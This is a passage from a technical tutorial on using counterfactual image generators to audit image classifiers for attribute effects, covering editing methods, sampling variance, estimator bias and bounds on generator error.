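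They edited sex in MIMIC-CXR images and measured how much the AUROC of the unchanged attributes changed from its value without guidance. It rose by 10.7 percentage points with ordinary guidance and by 0.6 with factored guidance. The corresponding figures were 9.0 for the HVAE trained with predictors and 5.7 for a later version designed to reduce amplification. Factored guidance still raised the AUROC for sex by 7.6 points.

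The formula assumes that the two groups are independent given the noisy image, so attributes that are hard to separate must go in the same group. Xia and colleagues treated sex, race and effusion as independent, and chose the weights by trial and error. The network was not trained on partly blank attributes, although they found no obvious artefacts from this. The 0.6 is a change relative to the unguided model, so it excludes any errors that model already makes.

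Amplification matters most when an auditor compares an edited image with the original photograph. If an edit meant to change only a woman's sex also exaggerates signs of her race, a classifier that responds to those signs will give a different score, and the auditor may attribute the difference to sex. Comparing the male version with a null edit, which leaves sex unchanged, at the same guidance strength should remove part of this error, because both images exaggerate the unchanged attributes.

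### Adding a causal model to an existing generator

Training a diffusion model for every new set of attributes takes a lot of compute. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) keeps a ready-made text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, unchanged and trains a smaller network alongside it. A causal model first computes the values of all the attributes after an intervention. Each value then adjusts its own placeholder word in the prompt, and training pushes the placeholders for different attributes apart. As before, the model edits the image by turning it into noise and then back into an image.

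The table compares it with three older methods on CelebA portraits. The first four rows give F1 scores for the edited attribute, where higher is better. The last two rows give LPIPS, which measures the visible change after a null edit, and FID, which measures how unrealistic the images are as a group; lower is better for both.

| | VAE | HVAE | GAN | *Causal-Adapter* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 35.0 | 65.4 | 41.3 | 58.5 |
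| Gender | 90.9 | 94.9 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| Beard | 29.6 | 44.1 | 23.3 | 52.1 |
| Baldness | 41.2 | 61.1 | 49.2 | 58.8 |
| LPIPS after null edit | 0.282 | 0.122 | 0.276 | 0.017 |
| FID | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 | 8.2 |

The adapter's pictures are far more realistic than the others, but the HVAE still does better on age and baldness. Training with attribute predictors helped the HVAE, but *Causal-Adapter* criticises this method for leaving artefacts that suit the predictor. Scores between 50 and 60 suggest that many edits to age, beards and baldness failed, although predictor errors could explain some of the low scores. An edit that doesn't appear in the image gives the auditor no information about the attribute and usually pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

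Because the causal model is separate from the image generator, the researchers could also test what happens when the graph is wrong. They used synthetic pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. When they moved the light, the average error in the shadow's length was 0.051 with the correct graph, 0.104 with an incorrect arrow and 0.235 without a graph. Without a graph, moving the light could also move the pendulum, because the two were correlated in the training pictures. An auditor with a slightly wrong graph may therefore get a sharp image in which one effect is the wrong size, which is hard to notice by eye.

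### Changing the size of one organ

If sex influences heart area, the generator has to change the heart by the right amount without altering the rest of the chest. Training it with an attribute predictor may not achieve this, because a network that estimates heart area from an X-ray may rely partly on overall brightness. The generator can then produce the desired estimate by changing the brightness.

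Xia, Sinclair and colleagues replaced the predictor with a segmentor, a network that marks which pixels belong to the heart or a lung. Adding up its pixel probabilities gives an area, and training pushes this area towards the requested value. The user enters a number instead of drawing the new outline. On PadChest, the average error in heart area after an edit was 14.2% without the extra training, 11.8% with a predictor and 8.5% with the segmentor, measured by a second segmentor not used in the training.

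The difference was clearer in scans of coronary arteries. The researchers edited the area of soft plaque, which should have left the artery's open channel unchanged. Training with a predictor increased the error in the channel's area from 5.8 to 12.6 square millimetres, while the error was 6.3 with the segmentor.

Total area does not specify where a change should happen. In *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis*, Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) divided each artery into three sections and measured them separately. For edits to the open channel in the far section, the error in that section fell from 66.8 with a predictor to 19.4 with the segmentor. The error in the middle section also fell, from 24.2 to 17.1, but this is still large for a section the edits were not meant to change. Both studies treated the measured structures in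 the arteries as independent of each other, which may not be true of real anatomy.

### Editing without going through noise

Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, edit an image without recovering the noise. They use a flow model, a relative of diffusion models that learns a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which to move each point on the straight path between an image and noise. The usual edit would follow the "female" velocities from the X-ray to noise and the "male" velocities back. Their method instead computes both velocities at each step and moves the image by the difference, which leaves it unchanged where the two agree.

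A null edit compares a velocity with itself, so the difference is always zero. Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove that the method then returns the original's internal representation unchanged, for any number of steps. Because the method guarantees this result, a perfect null edit is no evidence that the male version of an X-ray is right. The researchers also compare the two approaches on celebrity portraits and brain scans, and report trade-offs between making the requested change and keeping the person recognisable.

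They also prove that attribute predictors cannot show whether an edit preserves the rest of the image. If two editors produce exactly the requested attributes, any score that depends only on those attributes will be the same for both. For example, a predictor for sex would give both editors the same score even if one kept the patient's posture and old fracture and the other replaced them.

### Two causal models, one set of X-rays

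Even unlimited data may not determine the right counterfactual image, a problem called non-identifiability. Suppose the woman's heart is larger than those of 90% of women her age. One causal model gives her male version a heart larger than those of 90% of men. Another reverses the order and gives him a heart larger than those of only 10% of men. If both models match the distribution of heart areas among women and among men, they fit every X-ray and every label equally well. The second model is implausible, but only background knowledge can rule it out.

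The choice of model affects individual images more than averages. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.8 when a patient's heart is larger than the median for their sex and 0.2 when it is smaller. Under the first model, changing sex has no effect on anyone's score. Under the second, it lowers the score by 0.6 for half of the women and raises it by 0.6 for the other half. The average effect is zero either way, because both models produce the same population of male X-rays.

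An auditor who wants only CaCE can therefore tolerate this ambiguity if her images are a representative sample and no hidden factor confounds the attributes. The ambiguity matters when she explains one patient's score, or when she selects images by their content or score, as Bjøru and colleagues did in their make-up test.

Three assumptions together give a unique answer for a single-number attribute such as heart area:

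- **The causal graph is known and correct.**
- **The noise terms are independent**, so no hidden factor influences two attributes at once.
- **The attribute always rises with its noise**, or always falls with it, whatever the values of its causes.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues credit this result to Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, who also found conditions that allow some hidden confounding. The direction in the third assumption has to be the same for both sexes. Being able to compute the noise from the heart area is not enough, because that is also possible in the model that reverses the order. The earlier calculation, which carried +8 over from the woman to the man, assumed without stating it that the direction was the same.

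The third assumption has no obvious meaning for images, since noise with thousands of dimensions does not simply rise or fall. In their work on counterfactual image editing, Pan and Bareinboim separate the causal relations among attributes from the process that renders them as an image. The three assumptions can then determine the attributes, but the rendering needs a separate condition. According to Vishnubhatla and colleagues, a later paper by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues provides one by requiring the image model to be an optimal transport flow, which roughly means that it turns noise into images with as little total movement as possible. This condition is a many-dimensional version of always rising, but a developer has to impose it during training. Running a ready-made diffusion model backwards recovers noise that reproduces the image, but does not guarantee that this is the right noise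 to keep when changing the sex attribute.

The earlier methods have the same gap. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that different latents can explain an image equally well when the latents' distribution does not depend on the attributes. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* acknowledges the same problem with its identity code. In their second design, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues let the latents depend on the attributes, partly because this reduces the ambiguity.

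### Changing the pixels directly

Some attributes can be changed without a learned editor. Mammograms sometimes show circular markers that staff place on the skin. Xia and colleagues trained a diffusion model that could add or remove these markers, but when they used ordinary guidance to change breast density, more circles also appeared. An auditor interested only in the markers could instead draw a circle directly on the image. Every pixel outside the circle would stay the same, so no other attribute could change by accident, and she would not need a causal model to recover the patient's anatomy.

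Pasting works similarly for objects such as cars, although the edges, lighting and shadows may look wrong. Rendering the whole scene from a three-dimensional model corrects the shadows, because moving the car also moves its shadow. It also gives exact control over the camera and the light. But someone has to build the scene, and the classifier is then given only computer graphics.

These methods suit attributes that an auditor can draw or specify exactly. A patient's sex affects the soft tissue, heart and lungs, so changing it still requires a learned editor.

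## Estimating the average effect from samples

CaCE compares two means, each taken over every image that could arise under one intervention. An auditor cannot generate all of these images, so she estimates the means from random samples (the Monte Carlo method). How many images she needs depends largely on whether she draws the two samples separately or in matched pairs.

### Separate draws and matched pairs

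We can write G(c, a, z) for the image that a generator produces with the attribute set to c, the other attributes set to a, and random noise z. With separate draws, the procedure is:

1. Draw n combinations of a and z, with each a as frequent as it is in the population.
2. Generate G(1, a, z) from each combination and average the classifier's outputs.
3. Draw n new combinations, generate G(0, a, z) from each, and average the outputs again.
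4. Subtract the average for C = 0 from the average for C = 1.

With matched pairs, it is:

1. Draw n combinations of a and z, as before.
2. Generate two images from each combination, G(1, a, z) and G(0, a, z).
3. Subtract the classifier's output on the image with C = 0 from its output on the image with C = 1.
4. Average the n differences.

If the attribute causes other attributes and the auditor wants to include those effects, she recomputes the other attributes for each image in a pair, using the same noise for both.

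Both procedures estimate the same quantity, but their estimates vary by different amounts from one sample to the next. Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the classifier's outputs under the two interventions, σ₁ and σ₀ their standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between the two outputs in a pair. The variance of a difference is the average squared distance from its mean, and multiplying out the square gives

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

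Averaging n independent differences divides this by n. With separate draws the two outputs are unrelated, so ρ is 0 and the last term disappears:

separate draws: (σ₁² + σ₀²) / n

matched pairs: (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If both standard deviations are 0.30, the variance of a difference is 0.18 with separate draws and 0.018 in pairs with a correlation of 0.9. The n needed for an interval of ±0.01 is the variance of a difference multiplied by (1.96 / 0.01)².

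| | Standard error with 1,000 draws per arm | Draws per arm for ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 0.0134 | 6,915 |
| Pairs, correlation 0.5 | 0.0095 | 3,458 |
| Pairs, correlation 0.9 | 0.0042 | 692 |
| Pairs, correlation −1 | 0.0190 | 13,830 |

Pairing usually helps because the two images share a pose, a background and lighting, which affect both outputs in the same way. The last row shows an exception. Suppose eyeglasses raise a classifier's output from 0.2 to 0.8 for half of all faces and lower it from 0.8 to 0.2 for the other half. The standard deviations are again 0.30, but a high output on one image always goes with a low output on the other, so pairing doubles the variance. Pairs are still useful because they show that every face's output changed by 0.6, which two separate samples could not show.

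*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows the usual gain in precision from pairing, using a simulated economy run with and without a universal basic income. The 44 runs formed 22 pairs, and the two runs in each pair shared a random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random numbers. The estimated effect on an index of wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval excluded zero when Sharma analysed the runs as pairs (−0.052 to −0.027), but not when he treated them as independent (−0.097 to 0.018).

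Using the same seed does not guarantee a matched pair, however. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that a seed fixes the order of the random numbers but not what the program uses each one for. If a program draws one extra number to choose the colour of an added car, every later detail of the scene receives a different number than it would have without the car. Each batch of images still has the right distribution, so the average effect remains correct, but the pairs no longer match and the auditor loses the gain in precision. Buffalo and colleagues recommend tying each random number to the event it determines. With an image generator, it is often enough to draw z once and use it for both images.

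### Several edits of one photograph

The formulas above assume that the n differences are independent. This assumption fails if an auditor edits the same photograph several times, for example by drawing several latent vectors from an encoder. All the edits show the same person in the same pose, so if eyeglasses have an unusually large effect on one version, they probably do on the others too. Five edits of each of 200 photographs therefore contain less information than one edit of each of 1,000 photographs.

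The loss depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the differences that comes from differences between photographs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the standard correction to paired comparisons of language models. With m edits per photograph, it multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

If the intraclass correlation is 0.6, using five edits per photograph multiplies the variance of the estimated average by 3.4. The 1,000 differences then give the same precision as about 294 independent ones, and the standard error in the example rises from 0.0042 to 0.0078.

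Errors of this size occur in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a mathematics test for language models that contains 250 questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for the repeated questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages made it about three times as large.

A simple way to get a reliable interval is to bootstrap by resampling whole photographs. The auditor draws 200 photographs at random from her 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all five differences for each one she draws. She averages the differences, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Hill, 2026) uses this method on the results of sending 200 images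 to six commercial image editors, three times per editor. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) resamples whole charts, because questions about one chart share its layout, colours and values. When a patient has several X-rays in the collection, the auditor should resample patients instead of X-rays.

Extra edits of each photograph can still help, but they reduce only the variance that comes from editing. In the example, one edit of each of the 200 photographs would give a standard error of 0.0095. Five edits would reduce it to 0.0078, and no number of edits could bring it below 0.0073. If the intraclass correlation were 0.1, five edits would reduce the standard error to 0.0050. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two language models answer the same questions, the variation between repeated answers typically exceeds the variation between questions, so repeats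 are valuable there. An auditor can measure the variance between photographs and between edits in a small trial before deciding how many edits to make.

### Dec-CaCE and EncDec-CaCE

Goyal and colleagues define two estimators for a conditional VAE. Dec-CaCE is the decoder-only comparison described earlier, in which both images are generated:

Dec-CaCE = average of f(G(1, L, z)) − f(G(0, L, z))

EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image Iᵢ. The encoder infers a distribution of latent vectors for the image, and the decoder turns a draw from it into a counterfactual image Iᵢ′ with the attribute flipped. The estimator then compares the classifier's output on the *real* image with its output on the generated one:

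EncDec-CaCEᵢ = f(Iᵢ) − f(Iᵢ′) if the real image has the attribute

EncDec-CaCEᵢ = f(Iᵢ′) − f(Iᵢ) if it does not

Averaging these values over a set of images gives the effect for that set. In one example from Goyal and colleagues, a gender classifier gave a photograph of a person with eyeglasses a 0.88 probability of showing a woman. It gave the generated version without eyeglasses 0.40, so the estimated effect for this photograph is 0.48. In the classifier's training set, 95% of the images of women and 5% of the images of men showed eyeglasses.

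A weakness of EncDec-CaCE is that only one of the two images contains the generator's flaws. Suppose a classifier ignores eyeglasses, but the generator's blur lowers its output by 0.05. In Dec-CaCE both images are blurred, so the blur cancels and the estimate is zero. In EncDec-CaCE, the estimate is +0.05 for each photograph with eyeglasses and −0.05 for each photograph without them. If 10% of people wear eyeglasses, the average is

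0.1 × 0.05 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.04

The auditor would conclude that eyeglasses lower the score. If half of the people wore eyeglasses, the average would be zero, but the estimate for every photograph would still be wrong.

To avoid this, an auditor can compare the counterfactual image with a null edit of the same photograph. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) used reconstructed photographs as this baseline when auditing a classifier that rates attractiveness. The comparison removes flaws that affect both images equally, but neither it nor Dec-CaCE removes flaws that accompany the attribute, such as extra blur around generated eyeglasses. In tests where Goyal and colleagues knew the true effect, Dec-CaCE usually came closer to it.

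### Which images to average over

Dec-CaCE averages over new images that the generator produces from random noise, so its result applies to a population like the training set, except that the auditor chooses the mix of class labels. EncDec-CaCE can average over any set of real images. Goyal and colleagues suggest, for example, the images that a classifier gets wrong.

The average effect can vary considerably depending on which people it is averaged over. Suppose a classifier estimates whether someone is over 40, and eyeglasses raise its output by 0.20 for young faces and 0.02 for older ones. Young people make up 70% of those without eyeglasses and 30% of those with them. Adding eyeglasses to everyone who lacks them raises the output by an average of 0.146. Removing them from everyone who wears them lowers it by an average of 0.074. If 10% of people wear eyeglasses, the average effect over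 everyone is about 0.139.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* averaged only over images that lacked the attribute, which corresponds to the 0.146. That average is reasonable to report, but it is not the effect for the whole population. An auditor also has to decide whether her test images represent the people the classifier will be used on. If they do not, she can give more weight to groups that are too rare among them.

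Even with the right population, opposite effects can cancel out in a single average, so it helps to compute averages within groups as well. Group averages still hide variation within each group. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) explains that finer breakdowns preserve more of the variation but are harder to estimate.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that hair length had an effect almost only for women, so the average effect over everyone depends on the share of women in the sample. If the sample has few women, the average is close to zero, which is why it matters to break the result down by gender.

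To estimate the effect precisely in a small group, the auditor needs a separate sample from that group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, 692 random pairs will include about 35 from it. With the same variance as before, the interval is ±0.01 for the whole population but about ±0.044 for the group. The auditor can instead generate 692 pairs for each group and weight the groups by their population shares to compute the overall average. She should choose the groups in advance, because if she tests 20 groups at the 95% level and the attribute has no effect in any of them, about one will still appear to show an effect.

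### Averaging over ages and sexes for each patient

Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, use counterfactual images to evaluate a classifier patient by patient. They generate several versions of each patient's X-ray, with different ages and sexes, and average the classifier's predictions over them. The averaged prediction for patient i is

p̄ᵢ = (1/M) × Σₘ f(Iᵢ(aₘ))

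where Iᵢ(aₘ) is the patient's X-ray with age and sex set to aₘ, and M is the number of versions. The auditor chooses how often each age and sex should occur. Averaging in this way removes most of the influence of age and sex from the prediction, but the same versions can also measure that influence. For example, the mean output on the male versions minus the mean output on the female versions is the effect of sex for that patient.

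An average over versions can hide opposite changes just as an average over patients can. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore also define a flip rate, the share of versions that lead to a different decision from the original X-ray:

flip rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ [share of versions of i on the other side of the threshold from Iᵢ]

Here N is the number of patients. Changes in both directions count towards the flip rate, so they cannot cancel. But at a threshold of 0.5, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a flip, while a change from 0.51 to 0.99 does not.

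They also measure how badly the classifier does on the least favourable versions. The loss Lᵢ(a) is a penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct diagnosis. The tail risk is

tail risk = (1/N) × Σᵢ [mean of Lᵢ(a) over the worst share α of versions]

If each patient has 16 versions and α is 0.25, this averages the four highest losses for each patient.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested these measures on classifiers for pleural effusion. They used two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, which gave 16 counterfactual images per patient. The test sets contained 5,180 studies from CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays, and 28,189 from MIMIC-CXR.

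They planted biases of known relative strength in the classifiers in three ways. The first method added a constant to the classifier's score for female patients before converting it to a probability. The second removed most X-rays of men with effusion and of women without it from the training data, so that the classifier would learn to associate effusion with women. The third removed training images so that the classifier would associate effusion with old age. Each bias had three strengths, so there were three steps from the original classifier to the most biased version, and nine steps across the three biases. A good measure of risk should rise at every step.

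On CheXpert, the ordinary risk on the original X-rays rose at an average of 6.33 of the nine steps over three repetitions. The loss of the averaged prediction rose at 8.33 steps, the average loss over all 16 versions at 8.66, and the tail risks at 8.00 to 8.33. On MIMIC-CXR, the two counterfactual averages had a smaller advantage over ordinary risk. They rose at 8.00 to 8.33 steps, while ordinary risk rose at 7.00 for classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR and 6.66 for those trained on CheXpert.

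These counts treat every rise equally, regardless of its size. On CheXpert, the average loss over the 16 versions rose from 0.594 for the original classifier to 0.750 with the weakest age bias, then to 0.754 and 0.758 as the bias became stronger. The measure clearly detected the bias but barely distinguished between its strengths.

The flip rate is harder to interpret. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested the CheXpert classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, the classifier without planted bias changed its decision on 14.3% of the generated versions. The rate was 15.8% for the classifier with the strongest sex bias from altered training data, and 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. The classifier without planted bias may already have relied on age and sex, or it may have reacted to flaws in the generated images, and the flip rate does not show which. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their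 measures depend on the generator's realism and causal validity, and recommend using them alongside other tests.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* includes a useful control for this kind of measurement. The researchers trained classifiers at ten levels of correlation between effusion and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. As the correlation increased, changing the direction flipped more decisions, but random alterations made to the original X-rays without a generator flipped about the same share at every level. The classifiers were therefore not simply becoming more sensitive to any change in the image. A null edit would be a stronger control because it would include the generator's flaws, which the random alterations do not.

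### When a counterfactual average differs from a subgroup average

Ibrahim and colleagues also claim a statistical advantage for small subgroups. Suppose a test set of 1,000 patients has only 100 women. The usual way to estimate the classifier's mean output for women is to average over those 100. Ibrahim and colleagues propose generating a female version of every patient and averaging over all 1,000. They prove that the variance of this average is no greater than that of the usual one if

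σ²_gen ≤ σ² × (1 − n_z/n)

Here σ² is the variance of the classifier's output among women, σ²_gen is the extra variance from the generator's randomness, and n_z/n is the share of women. With 100 women in 1,000 patients, σ²_gen can be up to 90% of σ².

The proof assumes that both averages estimate the same number. That is true only if sex is unconfounded, meaning that nothing related to sex, other than its own effects, influences the classifier's output. Otherwise, the average over the 100 women estimates E[f(I) | female], while the average over 1,000 female versions estimates E[f(I) | do(female)].

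For example, suppose the men at this hospital happen to be older than the women, so 40% of the men have effusion but only 20% of the women. A classifier outputs 0.8 for patients with effusion and 0.2 for the rest, whatever their sex. Its mean output for the women is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

Among all 1,000 patients, 38% have effusion. Changing a patient's sex leaves their age and effusion as they were, so the mean output for the female versions is

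0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.428

The standard error falls from 0.024 to about 0.009, but the new estimate is of a different quantity. For an audit, 0.428 is the right number, because the male versions also average 0.428 and the estimated effect of sex is correctly zero. But it does not measure how the classifier scores the hospital's female patients.

Ibrahim and colleagues balanced their main test sets by sex, and equalised the prevalence of effusion across the sexes and three age groups, which should make this gap smaller there. But they also tested on a set with its natural mix of patients, where the gap could be larger. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) shows that a classifier can be unaffected by changes to a sensitive attribute and still treat the groups differently on average, if another attribute is correlated with the sensitive one.

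### What more images cannot fix

The intervals in this section measure only sampling error, which is how much the estimate would change if the auditor drew a new sample from the same generator. They don't measure how far the generator's images are from the true counterfactuals.

Suppose the true effect is 0.10, but the generator's errors raise the estimate by 0.05. With 692 pairs, the 95% interval will be about 0.14 to 0.16. With 69,200 pairs it will be about 0.149 to 0.151. The average squared error of the estimate is

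0.05² + 0.018 / n

and only the second term shrinks as n grows. At 692 pairs the typical error is already 0.0503, and no number of images can reduce it below 0.05. Resampling photographs cannot reveal the problem, because every resample contains images from the same generator. To detect the 0.05, an auditor needs a case in which she knows the true effect, or real images that show what the classifier's output should have been.

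## How faithful the generator has to be

More images cannot remove the generator's own errors, so an auditor needs to know how large these errors can be and which of them matter. For an attribute value c, we can write the response gap as

b_c = E[f(generated image with C = c)] − E[f(I) | do(C = c)]

If the auditor compares two generated images, each mean is off by its own gap:

estimated effect = (E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] + b₁) − (E[f(I) | do(C = 0)] + b₀) = CaCE + (b₁ − b₀)

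The error is therefore b₁ − b₀. Suppose adding eyeglasses truly raises a classifier's mean output from 0.40 to 0.60.

| | b₁ | b₀ | Mean with eyeglasses | Mean without | Effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True images | | | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
| Generator with equal gaps | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Generator with unequal gaps | −0.12 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

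The generator with unequal gaps is slightly closer to the truth on average (a mean gap of −0.07 against −0.08), but it halves the estimated effect.

Even a flaw that affects every image in the same way can produce unequal gaps. Many classifiers compute a raw score s and convert it to a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−s), a curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1. Suppose blur lowers the raw score by 0.5 on every generated image. An output of 0.50 without eyeglasses then falls to 0.38, but an output of 0.95 with eyeglasses falls only to 0.92, so the auditor gets an effect of 0.54 instead of 0.45. The blur would cancel if she averaged raw scores, but she would then be measuring a different quantity.

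EncDec-CaCE, which compares a real photograph with its generated counterfactual, has a different error: −b₀ for a photograph with eyeglasses and +b₁ for one without them. With eyeglasses in a share p of the photographs, and the same gaps for both kinds of photograph, the average error is

(1 − p) × b₁ − p × b₀

If both gaps equal b, the error is (1 − 2p) × b, so the blur in the earlier example cancelled only when half of the people wore eyeglasses. Unequal gaps do not cancel even at 50%. The gaps in the table cause an error of −0.106 if 10% of the photographs show eyeglasses and −0.05 if 50% do. The error at 50% is half of the −0.10 in the table because only one image in each pair comes from the generator.

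### A guarantee for any classifier

An auditor can rarely calculate b₁ and b₀, because she doesn't have the true images under each intervention. She might instead look for a property of the generator that would keep both gaps small for every classifier.

The total variation distance is such a property. Take any yes-or-no property of an image, and compare the share of true images that have it with the share of generated images that have it. The total variation distance is the largest difference for any property. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if some property holds for all the true images and none of the generated ones. (Some papers, including Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, use a scale from 0 to 2.)

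Suppose 30% of people with eyeglasses have thin frames, but a generator draws thin frames only 10% of the time and gets everything else right. The distance is 0.20. A classifier that outputs 1 for thick frames and 0 for thin ones has a gap of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, and no classifier with outputs between 0 and 1 can have a larger one. In general,

|b_c| ≤ total variation distance between true and generated images with C = c

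To see why, choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. Whether the output exceeds t is a yes-or-no property of the image, so the share of images with outputs above t differs between generated and true images by at most the distance. The mean output is the average of these shares over all thresholds, so it also differs by at most the distance. The error of the estimated effect, b₁ − b₀, is at most the sum of the distances for the two attribute values.

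The distance also determines how well anyone could tell generated images from real ones. In the example, the best detector calls thin frames real and thick frames generated. It is right about 30% of the real images and 90% of the generated ones, so on a balanced set it is right 60% of the time. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, derive the general rule:

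accuracy of the best detector = (1 + distance) / 2

An actual detector may be worse than the best possible one, so its accuracy shows only that the distance is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. If a detector is right 99% of the time, the distance is at least 0.98. The guarantee then limits the gap only to 0.98 or more, which is almost useless because no gap can exceed 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 in the effect, with the same distance for both attribute values, each distance would have to be at most 0.025. Even the best possible detector would then be right at most 51.25% of the time.

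### How well networks detect generated images

Current generators are far from that standard. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained three kinds of network to separate generated images from photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each detector was trained on 100,000 generated images and 100,000 photographs, then tested on another 50,000 of each. The table shows each detector's accuracy in per cent.

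| Generator | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-ViT-H/2 (diffusion, 256 × 256 pixels) | 99.95 | 98.06 | 99.89 |
| EDM2-XXL (diffusion, 512 × 512 pixels) | 99.73 | 95.15 | 86.44 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN, 256 × 256 pixels) | 99.69 | 99.95 | 96.85 |

As a control, the same networks were trained to separate two sets of images from a single generator. Accuracy stayed between 50.1% and 50.8%, close to the 50% expected when the sets don't differ systematically.

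ResNet-50 could still tell U-ViT images from photographs when given only parts of them. It was right 99.97% of the time with random 64 × 64 crops and 99.78% with only the central 16 × 16 pixels. The traces are therefore spread across the picture, so a detector doesn't need to find a badly drawn object.

Filtering the images by frequency showed which details the detector could use to identify generated ones. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry edges and texture. The detector did poorly with only the lowest frequencies but well with every other band, even the highest alone. You et al. conclude that the generator has learned broad shapes better than fine detail. Nineteen graduate students with machine learning experience also judged pairs of real and generated images. They could zoom in, but they did much worse than the networks.

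Part of the difference might come from processing, since ImageNet photographs have gone through JPEG compression. But that cannot explain why ResNet-50 also distinguished U-ViT's images from those of another diffusion model, DiT, with 99.66% accuracy. By contrast, most of the detectors were close to chance at separating images from the smallest and largest versions of EDM2. Generators seem to leave more similar traces when they are related. An auditor should therefore use the same generator for both attribute values, because otherwise there is little reason to expect the two gaps to match.

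A detector's failure to tell generated images from real ones is much weaker evidence than a success, because a better detector might still tell them apart. You et al. also tested CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images. Networks pretrained on ImageNet detected generated images with 89% to almost 100% accuracy, while the same kinds of network without pretraining reached only 53% to 57%. An auditor who had tried only the networks without pretraining might have thought that the distance between generated and real images was close to zero. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) gives the general rule that a detector's accuracy is a good measure of distance only if the detector is close to the best possible one.

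Images from newer generators can still be told apart from real photographs. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) had a vision-language model describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then used the descriptions as prompts for FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. The resulting 32,200 images had roughly the same content as the photographs, but a detector separated real from generated images almost perfectly within each animal category.

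Neither study tested edits of real photographs. An editor that passes the whole picture through a decoder redraws every pixel and could leave traces throughout the image, whereas drawing a marker directly on an X-ray changes only the pixels it covers.

### A bound for classifiers that change slowly

Total variation doesn't depend on how similar two images are. If a generator added the same invisible pattern to every image, a detector could always find it and the distance would be 1. Yet the pattern would barely affect a classifier whose output changes slowly as the pixels change, so we can derive another bound for such classifiers.

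A classifier is Lipschitz with constant L if, for any two images x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between their pixel values. Now pair every generated image with a true one, choosing the pairs so that the average distance within them is as small as possible. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance, W. The outputs for a pair differ by at most L times the distance between its images, and averaging over all pairs gives

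|b_c| ≤ L × W_c

Sriperumbudur and colleagues explain that, by a classical theorem, W is also the largest gap in means that a function with L = 1 can have. The bound is therefore the tightest available to an auditor whose only knowledge of the classifier is L.

Guaranteeing a small gap requires a very small L, even when the generator is accurate. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the image a distance of about 1.52. If the generator's images are that close to true ones, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 requires L to be no more than 0.033. Moving such a classifier's output from 0 to 1 would take a change about 20 times as large, or 20 of these steps in every value. Ordinary deep networks are much more sensitive than this. Changes computed for the purpose can reverse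 a network's answer while being too faint to see, and one such change is enough to show that L is large.

Calculating L is also difficult. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) notes that finding the exact constant of a deep network is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in general. Multiplying the constants of the layers is simpler, but it overestimates L because successive layers usually amplify different changes most. Many image classifiers consist of residual modules, which add a computed correction φ(x) to their input x. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) bounds the constant of one module by 1 plus the constant of φ. If φ has a constant of 1 in each of 16 modules, the product of the bounds is 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

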